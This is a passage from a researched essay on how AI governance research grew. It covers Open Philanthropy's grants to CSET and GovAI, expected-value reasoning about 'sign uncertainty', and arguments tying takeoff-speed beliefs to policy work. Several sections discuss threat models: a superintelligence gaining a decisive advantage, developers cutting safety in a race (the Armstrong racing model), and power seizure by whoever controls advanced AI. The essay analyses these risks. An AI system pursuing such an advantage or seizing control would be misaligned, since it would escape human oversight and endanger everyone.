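- Dewey Murdick, director of data science, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security and a programme manager at IARPA.
- William Hannas, lead analyst, had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch.
- Helen Toner, director of strategy, had moved from Open Philanthropy to Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of GovAI.
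- Tessa Baker, director of operations, had been a consultant to several government departments.
- Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor and faculty fellow, studied cybersecurity and statecraft.
- Jamie Baker, distinguished fellow, had served on the National Security Council staff and as chief judge of the US military's appeals court.
- Michael Sulmeyer, senior fellow, had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon.

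Toner was the clearest link between the foundation's early grants and CSET. She had investigated the Danzig and UCLA grants and spent time with GovAI's network before helping to run the new centre. GovAI had trained its people mainly to do research on advanced AI, while CSET hired people who already knew how Washington worked.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced the grant on 28 February, the same day Georgetown did. GPT-2 had come out two weeks earlier but didn't prompt the grant, which was awarded in January. Georgetown University called CSET the largest centre in the United States for AI and policy. Matheny said CSET started with AI because policymakers' demand for analysis had grown much faster than the supply, a simpler reason than any in the foundation's write-up.

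CSET planned to assess technology around the world, particularly in countries that concerned US policymakers, and to write reports and briefings with practical options. It also planned to train staff and students for jobs in policy. According to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its first two years would focus on national competitiveness, flows of talent and knowledge, and how AI related to other technologies.

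### The reasons written down in 2019

The foundation's main argument for the grant was that policymakers would need good advice on AI. It thought a key factor in whether AI benefits society is whether policymakers understand its possible benefits and risks, and how these bear on their options. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept progressing quickly. Governments might then fund AI on a large scale or regulate it, and either could do great good or great harm depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. The foundation wanted good advisers in place before those decisions came up.

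The foundation took from Danzig the view that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make accidents and emergent effects much worse. The emergent effects included arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. An official who shared these concerns would be less likely to think that security required only a lead over China. Danzig's report gives the argument less independent support than it appears to, because the foundation had paid for the report's publication, as it disclosed in a footnote. The report is better evidence of what the foundation cared about, because the manuscript already existed when the foundation chose to back it in 2017.

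The published case for CSET mentions neither takeoff speed nor the term "transformative AI". The nearest thing to a forecast is the conditional one about quick progress in research, which specialists could already see. Anyone who accepted it could support CSET whether they expected a fast takeoff, a gradual one or none.

Open Philanthropy's explanation for founding CSET doesn't mention a belief in gradual takeoff, but this is only weak evidence that takeoff played no part. CSET staff reviewed the text before publication, and a think tank that hoped to brief generals had good reason to avoid talk of superintelligence. The foundation also referred readers to its general case for spending on AI, which Karnofsky had set out in 2016. Still, it had written openly about transformative AI within twenty years when it explained the OpenAI grant.

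Open Philanthropy worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful in 2019, and that CSET might bring on such regulation by drawing officials' attention to AI and security. It believed that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. It was also unsure whether anyone understood advanced AI well enough yet to give useful advice about it.

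Its other grants were hard to reconcile with this fear of too much attention. In July 2018 it gave the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, $400,000 for a series of AI policy seminars. Good Ventures wrote that the series could help "raise the salience of AI policy" in Washington, and used almost the same words about a renewal in February 2020. The seminars reached congressional staff, officials and some members of Congress. Perhaps the foundation distinguished making officials aware of a subject from urging them to act on it, but in practice the first tends to lead to the second.

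The foundation's last reservation was that Matheny might leave, in which case it wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET's plans. He eventually left, and by 2025 he was president of RAND, where the foundation, whose trust in him evidently went beyond CSET, gave him $2.5 million to spend at his own discretion.

### Sign uncertainty

The worry about regulation is an example of a more general problem that Muehlhauser called "sign uncertainty" in a 2020 post. Funders face this problem when they don't know whether achieving a goal would be good or bad in the long run, which is different from not knowing whether a project will succeed.

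He gives the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might increase it by handing the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development, another of his examples, might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, but it would also leave less time to develop and test the technical and political measures that transformative AI would require.

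His worked example begins with a $1 million grant that has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. In a second version, the chance of benefit is the same, but the grant has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of doing nothing. The expected value falls by half, to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000, even though the grant is twice as likely to do good as harm.

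More generally, if the chance of benefit is *p* and the chance of equal harm is *q*, the expected value is 100 × (*p* − *q*) units. With *p* at 40%, raising *q* from 20% to 35% raises the cost of a unit to $200,000. If *q* reaches 40%, the expected benefit is zero, however much the funder spends. A foundation that makes risky bets in the hope of a few great successes can therefore tolerate many projects that achieve nothing, but far fewer that might do harm.

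By the same arithmetic, research could be worth funding even when it changed nothing directly. Suppose a study could show in advance whether the second grant would be harmful. The funder would then skip the grant in the 20% of cases where it was harmful and make it in the other 80%, at an expected cost of $800,000 and an expected benefit of 40 units. Each unit would cost $20,000 before adding the cost of the study, less than half the price without the study. Few studies could settle the question so completely, but in a field where nobody knew which policies would help, even partial answers had value.

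Training has a different advantage. Someone who learned about AI policy on a scholarship in 2020 could change their mind about regulation in 2023, whereas a law that turned out to be harmful would be hard to undo. Muehlhauser didn't make this argument explicitly, but it fits the work he chose to support. He wrote that the foundation focused on four activities:

- research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, for example at GovAI
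- research and advocacy for goals that the foundation had already come to favour
- field-building, through scholarships, career advice and institutions such as GovAI
- training and advice for governments and companies, for example through CSET and the Wilson Center.

He did not rule out advocacy, but he limited it to goals where he felt able to judge whether pursuing them would do more good than harm, and at the time he had no concrete list of them. The main goal he mentioned was high assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that an AI system will behave as intended. In 2020 the foundation paid the consultancy WestExec $540,000 to produce and distribute a report on how the Defense Department should test and verify deep learning systems, and paid Lohn $15,000 for a paper on the robustness of machine learning in safety-critical uses. Better testing of military AI seems unlikely to harm anyone,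 although a sceptic could say that governments will use weapons more readily if they are reliable.

The largest of the other 2020 grants, $594,240 before a small refund, went to scholarships for people exploring careers in AI policy. The Wilson Center received two more grants, totaling $864,980, for its seminars. Researchers at MIT under Neil Thompson received $550,688, according to Longterm Wiki's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2020)*, partly to study how better algorithms affect economic growth. Three small grants, to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Stanford and the consultancy Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel, paid for exploring possible projects on AI accidents in the context of technology competition, Danzig's theme, which the foundation had first funded three years earlier.

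Muehlhauser wrote that he ran into sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a project would help or hurt, more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas, such as technical AI safety research. This may help explain why the field had so little money outside CSET. A foundation with such doubts about many governance projects will turn down a good number of them, even if it thinks AI is among the most important problems in the world.

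Muehlhauser took his model of success from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and nobody could be sure who would control its more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, and Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report on the danger. They presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later recalled that the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks. Carter helped draft the law that followed, and by 2013 the programme it created had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads.

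Muehlhauser used the story only to show that work on governing a technology can have very large effects. He was not suggesting that AI resembled loose nuclear weapons or urgently needed arms control. The story is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and he allowed that the foundation might never fund anything as effective. But it helps explain why the foundation favoured Washington. Carter's team needed years of expertise before the crisis and access to senators once it came, and CSET was supposed to have both. Organisations based in Washington received about 93% of the $62 million, and even without CSET their share is close to 40%.

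Muehlhauser thought relatively few people in AI governance shared the foundation's focus on transformative AI. He found this understandable because the subject was speculative and lay beyond most organisations' planning horizons.

### CSET and GovAI after the second round

CSET received two more grants before its first one ran out. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy added $8 million, particularly for CSET's work on security and AI. In August it added $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The three grants total $101.92 million, all awarded more than a year before ChatGPT's release. By 2022 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, while GovAI listed ten people, including managers, when it relaunched in 2021.

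GovAI had received nearly $3 million from the foundation by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. The money came in two grants. The first, $450,000 in May 2020, paid for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. The second was $2,537,600 over two years, which Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* describes as money for building the field of AI governance research. GovAI planned to spend it on research and on a "talent pipeline" for newcomers.

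The $3 million figure leaves out the foundation's earlier support for Dafoe at Yale and Oxford, which brings the total given to GovAI and Dafoe by name to about $3.7 million. CSET received about 27 times as much. The $3.7 million still excludes whatever part of FHI's general funding reached GovAI while FHI hosted it. If the whole governance share of FHI's 2018 grant had gone to GovAI, and that share was as large as Muehlhauser's estimate allows, the total would be about $10 million, a tenth of what CSET received. The true total is probably much lower.

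GovAI and CSET therefore need separate explanations. Beliefs about advanced AI can explain much of GovAI's early growth, since its founders held and wrote down those beliefs, and its costs were low enough for a few sympathetic donors to cover. CSET's budget depended on a single decision by Open Philanthropy in January 2019, and the foundation thought it might not get as good a chance again for some time. It had found a leader it trusted, and it expected governments to want advice on AI and feared that they would otherwise think only about staying ahead. If Matheny had turned the job down, the foundation might still have spent tens of millions of dollars on AI governance before ChatGPT, but probably later, and perhaps on several smaller organisations.

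## Three arguments from takeoff beliefs to governance research

Knowing how beliefs about takeoff could lead people to fund or do governance research helps in judging whether those beliefs drove the field's growth. Some people argued for the research because they expected a fast takeoff, and others because they expected a gradual one. In 2016, Karnofsky made a case for it that depends on neither expectation.

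### Fast takeoff and the need to prepare early

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, set out a careful version of the fast-takeoff argument, which they had first drafted in 2016. They did not try to show that superintelligence was coming. They assumed that it would arrive this century and asked what would follow for public policy. In their scenario, cheap machines can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and the first superintelligent systems quickly build better ones. Their reasoning extends the Oxford-Cambridge centre's point about slow policy to the transition itself:

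1. A transition to superintelligence would change the world very quickly, and economic growth might become hundreds or thousands of times faster.
2. People usually need years or decades to design international norms, policies and institutions and put them in place.
3. Governments that started only after the transition had begun would therefore rush into bad rules or fall behind with good ones, and older agreements might break down.
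4. So anyone who wants the transition to go well should work on policy and cooperation before it begins.

The premise about institutions is the safest, because anyone can check it against past treaties. The premise about speed is doubtful, and Bostrom and colleagues offered it only as an assumption. They cited surveys in which AI researchers thought it 75% likely that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of human-level machines, but that is also consistent with a takeoff lasting decades.

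Another reason to act early was that nobody knew who would build advanced AI, or where or when. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, although both options average one life. Countries and companies that don't know who will win therefore have reason to agree to share the gains, much as people insure a house before they know whether it will burn. The Windfall Clause also depends on companies making the agreement before they know who will win.

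Explosive growth would also make sharing the wealth cheap. By their calculation, 5% of world output would pay everyone alive in 2018 $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50 to 75 times, or doubled about six times. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about 210 years. Hanson thought each doubling might take a year or even a month once machines reached human level.

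The best objection to preparing early is that nobody can write good policy for a world they can't foresee. Dafoe accepted much of this in his 2020 essay. Citing the history of nuclear weapons, he predicted that any plan for the international control of AI drawn up many years in advance was almost guaranteed to fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and described the politics they would bring, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see that the world would need some form of global control. But when governments tried to agree on control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details Wells could not have known, from espionage and bargaining over Eastern Europe to the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe thought the most serious plan of the time depended on the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer, and that Bernard Baruch, who presented it, distorted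 it and argued for it badly.

Dafoe replied that planning teaches people things that a written plan can't include. Someone who has spent years on the problem can adapt quickly when a real negotiation starts, provided that the people in power already trust them. This reply defends the argument but changes its conclusion. The Oxford-Cambridge centre of 2015 had promised policies for governments to enact, but if Dafoe was right, its most useful product would have been people who could write such policies later.

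### A model of racing developers

The fast-takeoff argument also concerns developers, who may rush and take risks if they expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a small mathematical model of this behavior two years before the first governance grants.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

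A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by being reckless.

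Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting corners where the gain equals the cost, at

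*s* = μ / (*en*)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where each team knows every team's. The table applies their formulas to four examples.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | μ | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
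|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With μ at 2 and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60% when nobody knows any team's capability. When two teams have information, halving the enmity cuts the risk by almost half. Information increases the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it has little other hope, and when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

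Most of the remedies are political. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and groups, merging rival projects, agreeing on common aims, and directing research towards kinds of AI where being careless gives little advantage. They noted that secrecy would reduce the danger in some cases but could also make trust harder to build.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *e* or μ for real AI developers. Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that all teams are equally hostile to one another, and that the first AI would be so powerful that only the first team's safety matters. The model does not include time, but a fast takeoff is one reason to believe the second assumption, because the first team's AI could become too advanced to catch before another team finished. In a gradual takeoff, the runner-up might catch up within months, so finishing first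 would be worth less.

Dafoe thought a weaker form of the argument would survive even then, one in which competition can do harm without anyone winning the race. If competitors can gain by giving up some safety, they can also gain by giving up privacy, equality or any other value that slows them down. He called the result "value erosion" and compared it with Christiano's worry about the rise of "greedy patterns".

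### Gradual takeoff and the importance of governments

Christiano, who defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, thought the dispute about speed was mainly about what happens before superintelligence. He argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will probably build slightly weaker AI first. That weaker AI would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power as superintelligence would. He attributed a different picture to believers in fast takeoff, in which the world looks much as it did in 2018 until somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

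Christiano offered this as a forecast, but it has direct implications for governance. If weaker systems change the economy first, governments and the public will get a warning. Many companies and countries will have strong AI by then, so no single laboratory will decide the outcome. Laws, markets and treaties will decide much of it, and it will matter a great deal whether officials understand AI.

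Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) supports a similar conclusion without relying on growth rates. As Dafoe summarised it, Drexler expected many superhuman but narrow AI services, which would be easier to build safely than a single general agent. In that world, asking who controls the superintelligence has no clear meaning, because power is spread among companies, states and programs.

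A sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. If change comes gradually and everyone sees it coming, society can deal with each problem as it arises, so there is little reason to pay researchers to think about it years ahead. This objection is serious because people who hear that takeoff will be slow often conclude that they needn't worry about it.

One reply is that a gradual takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the researcher Tom Davidson's later forecast, compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying. Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Bostrom and colleagues thought that good international institutions take years or decades to build, so even this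 gradual takeoff could be over before governments had built any.

Early warning could also come with problems. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but not clearly safer. In a slow takeoff, very capable AI would cause massive economic and probably social upheaval long before it became superhuman, and governments would have to handle the most dangerous systems during that upheaval.

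A warning helps only if somebody can act on it, which leads to Dafoe's main reply to the sceptic.

### Dafoe's case for a broad field

Dafoe wrote his September 2020 essay mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-run future. Many of them had come to AI governance through what he called the superintelligence perspective. He argued that this perspective described one sufficient route to an existential catastrophe but not the only one, and that they should also prepare for more conventional kinds of AI.

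Under the superintelligence perspective, which Dafoe tied to fast takeoff, governance has two main problems. The first is managing competition so that developers don't skimp on safety. The second, which he called constitution design, is how the winning developer should share control of its superintelligence and the wealth it creates. Both problems concern a small number of people. Dafoe concluded that the more someone worries about a machine soon gaining a decisive advantage through rapid self-improvement, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the groups most likely to build it and help them with their culture, organisation and safety expertise.

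A strong belief in fast takeoff is a better reason to work closely with DeepMind and OpenAI than to found a think tank in Washington. Bostrom and colleagues would add that agreements between states also need early work. Still, a funder certain of a fast takeoff would probably put most of its money into technical safety and the leading laboratories.

Dafoe's other two perspectives spread the risk over many more scenarios. In the ecology perspective, some AI systems are more like services or corporations than like agents. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes one such world, in which machines gradually displace people from the economy without superintelligence taking over at any particular moment. In the general-purpose-technology perspective, even mundane AI could change wages, surveillance, market power and the military balance. Dafoe thought this perspective was closest to that of most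 economists and policy analysts. He wrote that people who see much of the risk in these two ways will regard existing social systems as critical and want to work with social scientists and policymakers as well as AI researchers.

Dafoe also thought the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents was incomplete, because it covered only harms that a particular person could have prevented just beforehand by being better motivated or more competent. He added a third category, structural risk, and his example was the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any of these on one negligent engineer. This is his answer to sceptics who would deal with gradual harms as they arise, since a society can watch such a harm grow for decades without finding anyone whose behaviour it could change to stop it.

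In several of Dafoe's examples, ordinary technology leads indirectly to catastrophe. Better sensors and AI that can process satellite images might let a country find its enemy's nuclear weapons, which would make a first strike more tempting. Cheap surveillance and automated labour might let a government stay in power without public support. Polarised democracies might govern advanced AI badly when it came. He compared these indirect causes to smoking, because policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

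The weakness of this view is that it makes almost any topic in social science seem relevant. Dafoe admitted that this made setting priorities harder and more important, but he gave no method for doing so. He offered only a metaphor, in which the community should build a "Metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, not an isolated "Island".

Dafoe's view of what research is for also favoured a large field. He contrasted a "product model", in which the value of research lies in its written answers, with a "field building model", in which research also trains the people who do it, gives them intellectual authority and contacts, and helps institutes choose and place junior researchers. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from something other than the written product. He gave no calculation, and as head of an institute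 that trained people he had reason to like the conclusion. The estimate fits his prediction that plans written far in advance would fail, but it would be a poor guide for a field that never produced good research. Dafoe noted that the best way to build the field might still be to emphasise good written work.

The essay shows that by 2020 GovAI's founder did not base his case on any single takeoff speed, but it isn't evidence of why he planned the Yale group in 2016.

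### Karnofsky's case at any speed

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority that year. He used the foundation's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability, none of which requires a view about takeoff speed.

Karnofsky's case for importance started from his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He thought that misuse of such AI could do nearly limitless damage, and that accidents could also be globally catastrophic, though his impression was that people would probably prevent them. He multiplied the stakes by the chance and found that their size more than made up for the discount. Other things being equal, a cause with a 10% chance of mattering outweighs one that is certain to matter if its stakes are more than ten times as high. At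 the 1% chance that he felt highly confident about, the stakes must be more than a hundred times as high.

The twenty-year window mattered to Karnofsky because philanthropy can take a very long time to produce results, especially when it helps a field to grow. He pointed to past cases of this and therefore treated something that might happen in twenty years as urgent. If he had seen no real chance of transformative AI in that time, he would still have worked on the problem but given it a lower priority.

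Karnofsky considered the field neglected because only a few organisations worked on reducing the risks, and most had links to the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Elon Musk, who had paid for most of FLI's grants, was putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. He also wanted more institutions with policy expertise to think through scenarios, work out how governments and companies should respond, and look for signs that a scenario was becoming more likely. They could begin with nearer problems such as surveillance and drones.

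His biggest reservation was tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a hundred years away, and work on something so distant and unknown "could easily be futile". He had once believed that future AI would differ so much from current systems that technical work done now would be irrelevant. He gave that objection less weight after concluding that transformative AI might arrive within twenty years, since existing methods would then have less time to change. He had also met researchers with problems that seemed worth solving whenever transformative AI arrived. The foundation could also support people and institutions for their leadership and mission, without an immediate plan for impact, as it already did in immigration and macroeconomic policy.

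Karnofsky's argument supports AI safety work in general more directly than governance research. He listed several concrete technical problems but said only "preliminarily" that strategy and policy offered considerable scope for analysis. His argument bears on governance mainly through misuse, because even a perfectly obedient AI would not protect people from a dictator who owned it. He said he was particularly interested in ways to limit misuse.

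Speed comes up twice in Karnofsky's argument, though neither point is essential to it. He thought that rapid and unexpected progress would amplify all the risks, because society would have less chance to anticipate and adapt. Such progress might happen, he thought, if a few conceptual breakthroughs turned out to have very general uses. He also gave less priority to job losses and rising inequality, partly because they would probably develop gradually, "with opportunities to respond", and partly because they seemed less extreme and somewhat less neglected. His belief that these harms would be gradual therefore helped move money away from problems that Dafoe's general-purpose-technology perspective would later bring back into consideration.

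A later objection is that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Insurers can use records of past car accidents, and poker players can calculate from the rules of the game, but AI risk has neither a relevant record nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and an expected-value argument that works at 10% can fail at 0.01%.

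But the objection is strongest against laws that restrict people's freedom based on such numbers, the use that most worried Narayanan and Kapoor. They wanted *more* money for research on AI risks, provided that it covered the questions their own view made important, such as how criminals actually use AI. Karnofsky in 2016 was deciding how to spend staff time and grants. If he was wrong about the 10%, he would have wasted some of both, while a mistaken law would have burdened everyone. He also already worried about premature regulation, a concern his foundation later raised over CSET, so on this point he was closer to his later critics than one would guess from the probabilities.

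### Two opposite forecasts from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff, while another work of the same year expects something close to it. Both conclude that governments and researchers have much to prepare. These works came too late to influence the growth before ChatGPT, but they show that beliefs about takeoff speed are only loosely connected to the decision to work on governance.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade. In that scenario, the bombing of Hiroshima comes about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how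 to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry because people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it met to discuss Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results.

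They base the forecast on growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Suppose human effort starts at 100 and grows 4% a year, and AI effort starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year, which is slower than their estimate. The total rises from 101 to 114 in the first year, to 208 in the second and to about 1,112 in the third. Both kinds of effort grow at constant rates, but the yearly growth of the total rises from 13% to more than 430% in two years. A government that paid attention only when total growth became extraordinary would have very little time left.

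The objection MacAskill and Moorhouse take most seriously comes from people who also expect superintelligence. These people argue that a superintelligence aligned with human wishes can solve all the other problems, and that the other problems hardly matter if engineers fail to align it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some challenges will come before there is any aligned superintelligence to help. Some solutions also work only in advance, such as agreements to share power. Bostrom and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to sharing wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start now on spreading data centres and chip supply among democracies, building AI tools that improve group decisions, removing rules that would keep governments from using advanced AI, and designing law for digital beings and for resources in space.

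Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from building products, and both from the slow process of people changing their work to use those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They write that however fast AI methods improved, most benefits and harms would still come through use.

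Narayanan and Kapoor also treat racing as an old problem. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners all cut corners on safety until regulators forced them to bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been the most careful and has done best. They conclude that regulators should handle races sector by sector. Their evidence is weaker where the racing model is strongest, because a single disaster ends the race in that model, while regulators in these industries learned from accidents that society survived. They also exclude military AI, so their analysis doesn't settle much about rivalry between the United States and China.

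The governance work they recommend centres on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. It includes more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and requirements to report harmful incidents. They think these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. They oppose nonproliferation, which would limit powerful AI to a few actors through licences or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They argue that it would be hard to enforce and that a flaw in one of the few permitted models could spread to every product built on it.

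Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two worldviews favour opposite policies on this question. Keeping control of a superintelligence might require central power over AI, while protecting people from ordinary companies and governments that use AI for their own ends requires spreading that power out. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support competition and open models, and are ready to change course if AI develops differently. But views on centralisation don't exactly match beliefs about takeoff speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion, yet they also want many parties to keep access to frontier AI, because they fear that whoever controls superintelligence might seize power.

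Someone can reject the forecast and still accept the policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects do not imply that AI resembles earlier technologies. But it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because withholding tools from defenders would be even more dangerous if AI is not normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. A company has to reorganise its work before it gains much from AI, but an attacker can cause harm without doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor also think openly available models trail the best ones by months, so restricting releases would delay misuse only briefly. They therefore want governments to act before harm occurs, by screening synthetic biology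 orders more carefully and paying experts to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids.

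## Explanations that need no belief about takeoff

Between 2015 and 2021, people had good reasons to study AI governance even if they had no view about takeoff. AI systems were doing things that experts had expected to be years away, China's government had made AI a national priority, and officials elsewhere wanted advice that few people could give. If those reasons were enough, organizations like GovAI and CSET would have appeared whatever their founders thought about superintelligence.

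### AlphaGo and China's national plan

The Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the best human player in the world. According to the news site Quartz, as late as 2014 people still expected such a program to be a decade away. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the 2016 match received more attention in China than in the United States, and that many of China's leading computer scientists went to watch it.

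On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The target for the core AI industry that year was more than 1 trillion yuan, nearly seven times the target for 2020. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the plan also covered governance. The State Council wanted some ethical norms and regulations by 2020, a first set of AI laws and a capacity to assess and control AI's security by 2025, and a more comprehensive legal system by 2030. It worried about changes in employment, violations of privacy and trouble in international relations, concerns that don't depend on any view about superintelligence.

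American writers often call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". Harvard's Belfer Center uses the phrase, as does Axios (2017), which credits it to the New York Times. The evidence is thinner than this repetition suggests. According to Quartz's summary, the Times's reporting rested on two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government and said the defeats had played a role. In *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee points out that China's 2017 AI plan was published less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game. But the State Council had finished the text by 8 July, about six weeks after that game, which is very little time to write targets for a whole economy. The 2016 match is more likely to have influenced the plan. Even then, AlphaGo may only have sped up existing policy, because the plan refers to an earlier three-year AI programme. The private sector was also excited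 about AI. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes frequent AI conferences in China's leading cities and advertisements on the Shanghai metro for English lessons taught by AI.

The State Council cited rivalry as the reason for its AI plan, writing that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and national security, and that China had to seize the initiative. American analysts then drew the same conclusion from the Chinese plan. A group of translators finished an English version of the full text within twelve days, and Jeffrey Ding's report for GovAI followed eight months later.

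The plan helps explain why the field paid so much attention to China, but it came too late to explain why GovAI began. By September 2016, Flynn and Dafoe had already planned their research group, whose subjects would include great-power peace.

### Officials who wanted advice

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, as part of the annual defence bill. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI.

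The commission was already five months old when Open Philanthropy made the CSET grant, which is the best evidence that CSET met an existing demand. Matheny's seat on the commission put him in a good position to judge that demand.

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than thirty other countries and regions had published similar documents by December 2020, according to the AI Index (2021), an annual statistical report from Stanford University. The same report found that the Congressional Record mentioned AI more than three times as often during the 116th Congress (January 2019 to January 2021) as during the 115th.

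The congressional figure is weaker evidence than the thirty strategies, because some of the attention in Congress could be a result of the new institutions. Nearly all of the 116th Congress took place after the CSET grant, and CSET's staff were testifying and giving briefings by then. A few dozen researchers in Oxford and Washington can hardly have prompted most of the thirty strategies.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

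OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, publishing the full model in November 2019 after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-3 followed in mid-2020 with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

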